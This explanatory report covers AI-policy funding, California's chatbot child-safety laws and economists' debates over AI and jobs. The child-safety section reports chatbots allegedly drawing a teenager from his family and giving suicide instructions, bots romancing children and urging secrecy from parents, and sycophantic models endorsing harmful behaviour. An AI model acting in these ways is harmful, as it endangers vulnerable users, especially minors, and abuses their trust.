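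The separate list from Google's policy team for 2025 includes AEI, Cato, Mercatus, R Street, the Abundance Institute, FAI and American Compass, along with liberal groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress. It gives no amounts and does not include the Heritage Foundation or the Institute for Family Studies. Truthout's *The Googlization of the Far Right* reports that R Street, Cato and Mercatus were already receiving substantial Google grants by 2013, long before ChatGPT.

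| Organisation | Money | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | OpenAI, August 2026; Google, 2025 | Pethokoukis attacks the "AI safety establishment", 1 August 2026 | Pethokoukis attacks "techno-panic", 21 September 2026 |
| Abundance Institute | OpenAI, August 2026; Google, 2025 | Primer against technopanic, May 2024 | Results of the OpenAI project due in 2027 |
| American Compass | Google, 2025 and April 2026 | Littlejohn warns that AI threatens children, September 2025 | Littlejohn compares AI to a runaway train, August 2026 |
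| R Street | Google, by 2013 and again in 2023 | No useful comparison, because the money came before the AI debate | Opposes most AI safety regulation |

Pethokoukis wrote much the same thing before and after OpenAI's grant. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, published 16 days before the grant, he complained that the safety establishment was "already printing the permission slips". Five weeks after it, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, he attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption. The grant went to a different project at AEI, so he had little reason to change his mind.

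Littlejohn's case is more telling because he disagrees with his employer's donor. He wrote in *The right's looming war over AI* that AI threatened children. Four months after Google announced its new grant to American Compass, he told The American Conservative that AI was "already inflicting clear harms" on children, workers and communities. The grant evidently did not stop him from criticizing AI, though he was also speaking as an adviser to the Alliance for a Better Future.

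Donors sometimes punish criticism. The Tech Transparency Project says that New America, a left-leaning think tank, ousted a prominent critic of Google after Eric Schmidt, a major donor and then executive chairman of Google's parent company, reportedly complained. Most such pressure would never become public, so the few writers who kept their views are limited evidence that it is rare.

For the free-market groups, a simpler explanation is that companies fund groups that already agree with them. Mercatus's long record of opposing regulation would appeal to a technology company whether or not the company had ever given it money. A Google spokesperson quoted in *Google removes over 50 DEI groups from a list of groups* (Davis, 2025) said the company contributes to groups across the political spectrum that "advocate for pro-innovation policies". The Future of Life Institute presumably chose the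 Institute for Family Studies because they already agreed, too. Such grants can change a debate even if they change no one's mind, because they let groups that share the donor's views hire more staff and publish more.

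## Child safety and the coalition that OpenAI funded

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April. According to Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter technology laws, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from people who could have helped and gave him instructions for ending his life. A single death is far below the threshold of the state laws on catastrophic risk, but many parents, state officials and social conservatives saw Adam's as the clearest example of an unsafe AI system.

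*SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists eight cases in which chatbots have been linked to suicide, self-harm or violence by a teenager or young adult. The youngest to die was Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not alerted Canadian police.

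The committee's staff attribute part of the danger to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Such agreement can endanger a teenager who has concluded that life is pointless. Developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that support what they already think. Staff cite a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists, in which models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering models more, so a company that wants people to keep chatting has a reason to leave the flattery in.

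Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the families' lawsuits. Chat logs show what a model wrote, but not whether the user would have lived if they had never used the chatbot. In a Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the family proceed with claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product. The parties then settled, so the court never decided what had caused his death.

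### The attorneys general

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general, led by Republicans from South Carolina and Tennessee and Democrats from Illinois and North Carolina, wrote to AI companies about children and chatbots (Moore, 2026, *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*). That December, 42 attorneys general wrote a letter describing bots with adult personas that pursued romances with children and told them to keep it from their parents. The attorneys general asked for independent audits and for companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

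In January 2026, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company. In June, his Florida counterpart, James Uthmeier, filed the first state civil suit against OpenAI. He also sued Altman and alleged that the company had concealed risks, especially to children and teenagers.

Other states have opened investigations. In 2025 Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had marketed chatbots as mental health tools that children might use. Moore reports that in June 2026 a coalition of states led by New York's Democratic attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its treatment of minors, its advertising and other practices.

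A deception claim like Florida's is in one respect easier to prove than a family's claim over a death, because the state generally has to show that the company misled its customers, not that the chatbot caused a particular suicide. Courts may therefore have to decide what a company promises when it calls a chatbot safe.

### Two rival ballot measures, then one

California's legislature passed two bills on chatbots and children in 2025. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to AI. Child safety groups dropped their support for it after amendments that they thought conceded too much to the industry, CalMatters (2025) reported. Some of them backed AB 1064 instead, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have kept minors from using companion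 chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and similar behaviour.

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 that October but vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

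Californians can also pass laws directly by popular vote, and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that revived much of AB 1064. In December, OpenAI responded with its own measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, submitted by the lawyer Hiltachk (2025). It largely repeated SB 243, which was already law, but named the Common Sense measure as conflicting. If voters approved both, only the measure with more votes would take effect. A voter who supported both could therefore have helped OpenAI's weaker measure block the stronger one. Common Sense's measure had a similar rule, so it could also have blocked OpenAI's.

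On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author, although Hiltachk filed the text as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. According to CalMatters (2026), Common Sense gave up its proposals to ban smartphones in schools and to bar minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

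The table compares the three proposals with the law that California eventually passed, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law.

| | OpenAI's measure (December 2025) | Common Sense's measure (late 2025) | Joint measure (January 2026) | Adam's Law (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None; special duties for users the company knows are minors | None in the state analyst's summary | Company estimates age, or uses a signal from the device or app store | Mainly the device or app store signal, or child protections for everyone |
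| Main duties | Suicide protocol; notice that the chatbot is AI; reminders to take breaks | Ban on products that pose an "unacceptable risk" to children | Yearly risk assessment; measures against manipulation; parental controls | Risk assessment before release; measures against simulated romance and flattery; default limit of two hours a day |
| Audits | None | By state-certified auditors, with summaries in a public database | Yearly; full reports confidential | First by 2029, then every two years; full reports confidential |
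| Liability | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | State penalties of $25,000; families can sue for triple damages | Only the attorney general enforces the new duties, for up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | Penalties up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional; families can sue over many of the duties |

In the joint proposal (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, 2026), Common Sense won four additions to OpenAI's December text: age checks, audits, a ban on advertising that tracks children across websites, and rules against chatbots that isolate children from family and friends. It lost the product ban and most of the liability in its original proposal, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) had reviewed.

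### The objections to the joint measure

The leaders of eight child safety and technology groups set out their complaints in a letter to legislators on 4 February (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They objected above all to the definition of "severe harm", which determined the risks a company had to assess and reduce. It covered only significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so a child's lasting depression caused by a chatbot would not have counted. Families could not have sued over breaches of the new duties. Legislators would have needed a two-thirds majority to amend the law, and could have amended it only in ways that furthered its purposes.

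Those criticisms match the text, but others in the letter go too far. The measure required a warning to parents at a "material risk", but Bennett and colleagues wrote that a company would have to warn them only if it was certain a child would be harmed. OpenAI had moved its business into a for-profit corporation the previous October, but they thought it might escape the limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit. They also warned that the measure appeared to prevent class actions, in which many victims sue together, and the wording on this is unclear. The measure expressly preserved individual suits for actual harm under other state laws but left out class actions, and a company's lawyers could have argued that the omission was deliberate.

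Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, presented the deal as strategy, saying he would use any political tool available to get most of what he wanted for children, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. John Bennett, the letter's first signatory, complained that Steyer had negotiated without the groups that had worked with him on earlier bills. Bennett would have expected an advocate to start with a very strong measure and use it to bargain with the legislature.

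Common Sense met its critics in February, and the two sponsors put the measure on hold. On 12 February, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the decision and promised to fight any bill that copied the measure (Fairplay (2026)). OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, noting that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations (EPIC (2026)).

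### What the coalition told its members

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition appeared in public on 17 March. The San Francisco Standard then reported that OpenAI had funded it entirely. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the committee on 8 January, the date on the joint measure's filing, according to a summary of the Standard's report published by Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company. OpenAI pledged $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by IBTimes UK.

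In February the organisers emailed child safety groups, describing the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". In March they asked groups, including some they had contacted before, to endorse a list of policy priorities, according to an encyclopedia article on the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Some recipients said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and neither the coalition's homepage nor its list of members mentioned the company.

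At least two groups left the coalition when they found out that OpenAI was funding it. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that one organiser told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", though not necessarily outright lies. Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, discovered the connection before joining and declined, saying he did not want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children".

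OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the ballot measure in January, but its control of the coalition was much harder to see. NBC Bay Area even reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the group, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

The omission matters even if every policy on the list was good. Legislators treat an endorsement from a child safety group as an independent opinion. A small group with no lawyer may sign a list after a quick look if it seems to come from fellow advocates. It would probably check the liability clauses if it knew that a defendant in several lawsuits had paid for the campaign.

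### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote a stricter bill based on the joint measure's framework. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers severe emotional harm, financial harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, as well as physical injury, and lets a family sue over harm to a single child. This comes close to the Safety Conception, but only for children using companion chatbots.

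The bill also became weaker in places over the summer. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July required yearly audits, explicitly provided for punitive damages, and required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. The final law requires audits every two years, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from them until 2032, and does not mention punitive damages. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, a company may give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead of telling a parent. But legislators also added measures, which several child advocates had wanted, against simulated romance and against encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

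Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the July version as too prescriptive. OpenAI supported the final bill. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) said the bill built on the company's work on the joint measure, and praised the bill for preserving teenagers' access to AI and "responsible uses of memory". The law switches off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default, with more flexibility for users aged 16 and 17. OpenAI also described its own protections for teenagers, including a ban on romantic engagement and alerts to parents in high-risk situations.

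The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. In it, Adam Raine's parents called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". Newsom signed it on 10 September. Most of its duties begin in July 2027.

### Did the deal help children or OpenAI?

The January text gives good support to the charge that OpenAI used a popular cause to limit its own liability. The measure would have given the company a law that had children in its title, carried small penalties and was hard to amend quickly. The final law shows that critics could get more by refusing, since it restored families' right to sue and counted emotional harm.

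Steyer's defenders can argue that a ballot fight with OpenAI might have turned out worse. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million to pass a California ballot measure that largely exempted them from a labour law. A similar campaign by OpenAI might have beaten Common Sense's measure and left California with little more than SB 243, which legislators could then have changed only with a two-thirds vote. OpenAI would also have found it awkward to oppose age checks, risk assessments and audits in the legislature after publicly accepting them. It fought AB 1064 in 2025 but endorsed a bill with some of the same aims a year later.

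OpenAI also faced pressure apart from the deal. Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064, and more families were suing. Nobody can say how much of Adam's Law would exist without the January agreement. The two judgements can both be true, because Common Sense may have secured real concessions from a company that was mainly trying to control its legal risk.

OpenAI made a similar move in Congress in May 2026, when it endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill aimed largely at social media. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called the bill a "big and important step", according to the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-wrote the bill. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), Golin welcomed the momentum, but his group added that parents and advocates deserved to be heard more than technology companies.

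### Gifts to the attorneys general's associations

Attorneys general enforce many of these laws, and most attorneys general are elected. Each party has a national association that raises money for their campaigns. Moore found in the associations' tax filings that large technology companies gave the two associations more than $2 million between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, over half of it in the last few months of that period.

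| Company | Democratic association | Republican association |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Google | $300,000 | $250,000 in spring 2026, plus gifts in 2025 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | $125,000 in spring 2026, plus gifts in 2025 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | None | $250,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None |

OpenAI made its first gifts, $75,000 to each association, in April and May 2025. At the time it needed the Democratic attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, which they did that October after demanding changes. OpenAI gave the Democratic association another $125,000 in March 2026, three months before James's coalition subpoenaed the company.

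The timing suggests that companies want goodwill from officials who can sue them, and matching gifts to both parties suggest that they care more about access than ideology. But the filings do not show that any official did a donor a favour. Uthmeier sued OpenAI a year after the company gave to his party's association. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already investigating xAI over sexualised deepfakes when it donated to the Democrats.

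Lawsuits that go ahead are poor evidence that gifts have no effect, because influence would be more likely to appear in cases that were never opened or in lenient settlements. A researcher could look for it by comparing how attorneys general of the same party treated companies that donated and similar companies that did not. There are too few state cases against AI companies for that comparison to reveal much yet.

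## Economists, the AI companies that hire them, and the 2026 statement on jobs

An economist who advises a government usually asks how much it is worth spending to make deaths rarer, whereas a court hearing a family's lawsuit has to decide whether a company caused one particular death. The economist's answer depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what prevention costs and which benefits people would give up. In principle, economists can use this method to compare harms as different as an engineered pandemic and mass layoffs.

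That scale is money, even when the harm is death. US agencies that write safety rules value a life at $10 million or more. Suppose a rule costs $60 million and removes a one-in-100,000 risk of death for a million people. It saves ten lives on average, worth $100 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test. If the rule also kept people from using products worth $50 million to them, its total cost would be $110 million and it would fail.

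This method treats job loss very differently from death. If AI puts an accountant out of work but lets her clients file their taxes for less, an economist subtracts her loss from their gain and counts the change as an improvement if the result is positive. The result does not depend on whether anyone compensates the accountant, which is a separate, political question.

### How much to spend to prevent extinction

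Charles "Chad" Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, applied the method to the largest AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million figure, which implies that an average American should be willing to pay 1% of that amount, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000, but people could spread the payment over ten or twenty years.

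How much they should actually pay depends on what the money buys. In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption and prevention. Each extra dollar of prevention costs some enjoyment today and slightly raises the chance of being alive later. At the best split the two effects are equal, which leads to this formula:

prevention spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

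Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, which comes to about 180 ($10 million divided by $56,000). With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

In the full model, Jones assumes that the danger comes once, ten years from now, and that half of the risk would remain however much was spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He also assumes that people care only about their own lives, not future generations. Their best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share is so much higher than 1.8% because effectiveness in the full model is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious figure.

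The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
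| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of a life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Halving the risk roughly halves the amount people should spend on prevention. They should spend less than in the baseline if spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, because prevention would be a poor use of money. They should also spend less if it removed 80%, because prevention would take less money.

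In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero if only a tenth of the risk can be removed, or if the risk is only 0.1% to begin with. With everything else at the baseline, it is zero for any risk below about 0.24%. Two people could therefore accept the whole model and still disagree about spending. Someone who believes AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone should want the United States to spend nothing, while someone who believes the chance is 1% should want it to spend more than $4 trillion a year.

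Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 290 times what the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away within a year.

The inputs that matter most have the least evidence. Jones treats the 1% risk as a reasonable benchmark. It is lower than the median answer of 5% or 10% in a large survey of AI researchers, but those answers are opinions too. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, and drawing values at random doesn't solve that problem, because Jones chose the ranges. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%,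 but he says there is little sense that this was the right amount.

His result still matters for the argument about effective altruism, because it does not rely on longtermism. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that a democratic government could not follow the longtermist argument, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. A critic who rejects longtermism therefore still has to dispute the size of the risk or the chance of reducing it.

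The paper leaves out one part of the method, the benefits forgone, because Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway. He had studied that trade-off in 2024, imagining an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, since people would gain years of life as well as income. The two results are compatible, and a government that accepted both might want rapid development and enormous spending on safety.

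### What forecasters expect for growth and jobs

Economists need forecasts of employment and growth to weigh job loss. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026 with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

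Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, overall and for each scenario. The survey took them eight hours on average.

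| Group | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast, late 2040s | The same if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expect very capable AI but a fairly ordinary economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives their reasons: electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, populations are ageing, and data centres need chips and power stations that take years to build.

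The economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, equivalent to some 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. The economists are far from sure about growth in this scenario, with the median economist's range running from 1% to 7% a year.

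Karger and colleagues found that experts who imagined the same powerful AI still made very different economic forecasts for 2050. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who had recently been an economist at OpenAI when he argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better tests of AI models would therefore settle less of this dispute than one might hope.

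The groups also differed on remedies. Nearly 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but only 14% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The economists expected retraining to add about 2.8 million people to the workforce if AI progressed rapidly, and they gave it a 10% chance of becoming law.

The institute calls its participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from its pool of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top journals. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds and ended up with 121. They found that adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but this can't correct for whatever else distinguishes people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

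Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the work, though a funder worried about catastrophe might have preferred more alarming forecasts. The questions covered growth, jobs, inequality and policy, but some economists raised extinction and war when explaining their answers.

### Eighty-eight words about jobs

On 13 July 2026, a group of economists released a statement much more urgent in tone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Its four organisers are Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab; Ajay Agrawal, who teaches at the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic; and Cunningham, who now works at the model-testing nonprofit METR.

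The 88-word statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could change the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. It mentions large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

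Job displacement is the only risk the statement mentions. It leaves out extinction, cyberattacks, discrimination and harm to children. It also omits inequality, although Agrawal warned in the accompanying press release that AI could severely concentrate wealth. The 2023 statement on extinction was even shorter and also proposed no policy. A legislator who read only these two statements would learn about extinction and job loss but not the other risks.

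More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement at first, and within days nearly 2,000 people had signed. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, the signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios observed that the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Silicon Canals noted that they signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

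The most surprising signatory was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He said he could not have signed the first version and had helped revise it. He agreed above all with the statement's ending, because he has argued for more than a decade that AI should complement workers. In his view, companies pursuing artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work.

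Acemoglu had also changed his mind about the technology. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration in AI capabilities around the start of 2026 had surprised him. He still thought it unrealistic to expect AI to take half of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested it would. But he was certain that AI could do 10% of jobs or tasks within ten years, and thought the disruption would be "huge". Much of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took place before or during that acceleration, so its participants might give different answers now.

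The survey and the statement are closer than they sound. The signatories wrote that AI "could" transform the economy, and an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance can agree with that. Survey respondents also had to put numbers on their beliefs, while people who expect mild disruption and people who expect the end of paid work could both sign the statement.

### Who should steer, and with what evidence

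John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act before anyone understood the problem. He wrote that he was glad nobody had "decided to 'steer' the development of the steam engine". He expanded on this in a podcast for the Cato Institute, where he is an adjunct scholar. Google helps fund the institute.

Cochrane ranks job loss below cyberattacks and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and calls it "the non-economist's first worry about any new technology". Tractors and mechanical looms destroyed jobs, he argues, but cheaper goods and new businesses created more. When a tool makes workers more productive, a company can lower its prices, sell more and still employ as many people as before. If AI does cause mass unemployment, governments can respond when they see it.

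He also accuses his colleagues of abandoning their own method. He says an economist who wants regulation should first identify a market failure, meaning a reason why private decisions lead to a bad result for society, and then show that a rule would fix it, but the statement does neither.

For catastrophic risk, the market failure is easy to identify. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the profits while strangers bear most of the danger, as Jones points out at the end of his paper. A market failure is harder to identify for jobs, but there are candidates. Karger and colleagues cite research arguing that tax systems favour machines over people, because companies can deduct the cost of automation while governments tax wages. That bias could lead a firm to automate a job that a person does more cheaply. It would justify changing the tax rules, but it gives much less support to officials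 who want to decide which kinds of AI systems companies should build.

Other economists thought the word "steer" was too strong. Andrew McAfee of MIT, Brynjolfsson's friend and frequent co-author, explains in geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he rewrote the text instead of signing it. In his version, he asks for the ability to respond quickly to AI's effects and puts the gains in living standards before the harms. He and Brynjolfsson share a commercial interest in AI because they founded a company that helps organisations adapt to it, but they still disagree about the remedy.

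The blogger Noah Smith refused to sign the statement because the organisers might later attach policies to his name. In his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he argues that inventors cannot know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that AI would soon put radiologists out of work, but hospitals went on to hire more of them. The economist Mordecai Kurz signed the statement but told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

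In July 2026, labour-market evidence mostly favoured the sceptics, though there were worrying signs for young workers. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and changes in employment. In payroll records analysed by Brynjolfsson's lab, early-career jobs shrank by 2.7% that year, while jobs for workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 1.6%. A Danish study had found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not closely linked to whether their employers used AI.

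Cochrane's advice to wait and see becomes risky if the change takes only a few years, because a government can't design and pass a new unemployment insurance system during a crisis. Cochrane acknowledges that even the mechanical loom ruined the hand-weavers who competed with it. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's (2026) *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, fears a faster version of the weavers' collapse.

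Some preparations make sense on either view. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts experts by whether they expect mass displacement within about a decade, gradual change, or more new jobs than losses. He recommends better data and trials of applied training and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. These measures cost little if the disruption never comes. Brynjolfsson has also named better data as one of his highest priorities. Requiring companies to get permission before they release a model would be much riskier, and the statement is worded loosely enough to cover both that requirement and the preparations Tawil recommends.

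### The economists who joined the companies

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic hired Jones and Korinek, and Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago. All three are on leave from their universities, according to the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). The companies can offer better pay, computing power and data that no university has. In return, they get researchers who still have some of the authority of outside experts. In July, the Federal Reserve appointed Jones to a task force on AI, where Anthropic says he serves as an independent expert.

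OpenAI has built a wider network of economists. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University. OpenAI lists three professors as part-time "economists in residence" and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. It also supports 14 outside projects through its Economic Research Exchange and gives grants to think tanks. One participant in the Exchange, Anders Humlum, co-wrote the Danish study that found little link between AI and young workers' job losses. OpenAI may have liked that conclusion, but it did not pay for it, because he published the study before the Exchange announced its first group.

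Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a large technology company, told Tiku that even the prospect of a job can narrow what academics study. He said most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic one day. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a super PAC that Anthropic backs, compared the new hires to climate researchers at Exxon. He said former academics had sent him papers that their new employers would not let them publish, but he would not name the companies.

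Molly Kinder, who runs a new organisation on AI and workers, was more hopeful. She expected the new hires to press for the release of more data, and noted that Anthropic already shares figures on how people use Claude. But she said that few economists both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and that it would be a serious loss if those few could not speak freely.

The companies' data is less useful for predicting job loss than many outsiders assume. Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026. When policymakers asked her about this at the Delhi summit that February, she explained that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT give only partial evidence. They can't show whether an employer is about to replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent. To learn that, she told Tiku, someone has to watch the employer reorganise the work to do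 without that person.

Suppose a call-centre worker uses a chatbot every day to draft replies. The AI company's records show that she works faster with the chatbot, but not whether her employer plans to give her better work or close the call centre. If she loses her job, she disappears from the data. A company that studies only its users will therefore tend to find that AI helps workers.

Even the basic measures of which jobs are "exposed" to AI give different results. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them, Lichtenberg reported. One uses conversations with Claude, another uses Microsoft's Copilot, and the others rely on expert judgement, ChatGPT's own ratings and job advertisements. They differ most on the occupations that people most often call endangered, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, so a legislator who wants to direct help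 to those workers would get a different list from each method.

### OpenAI's research team and the charge of advocacy

Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that advised it on readiness for artificial general intelligence and moved the team's economic researchers under Chatterji. Miles Brundage, who had led the team, left the company and said it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

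Cunningham left the following September. That December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms (excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two economic researchers. They also said that Cunningham, in a farewell message to colleagues, described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED.

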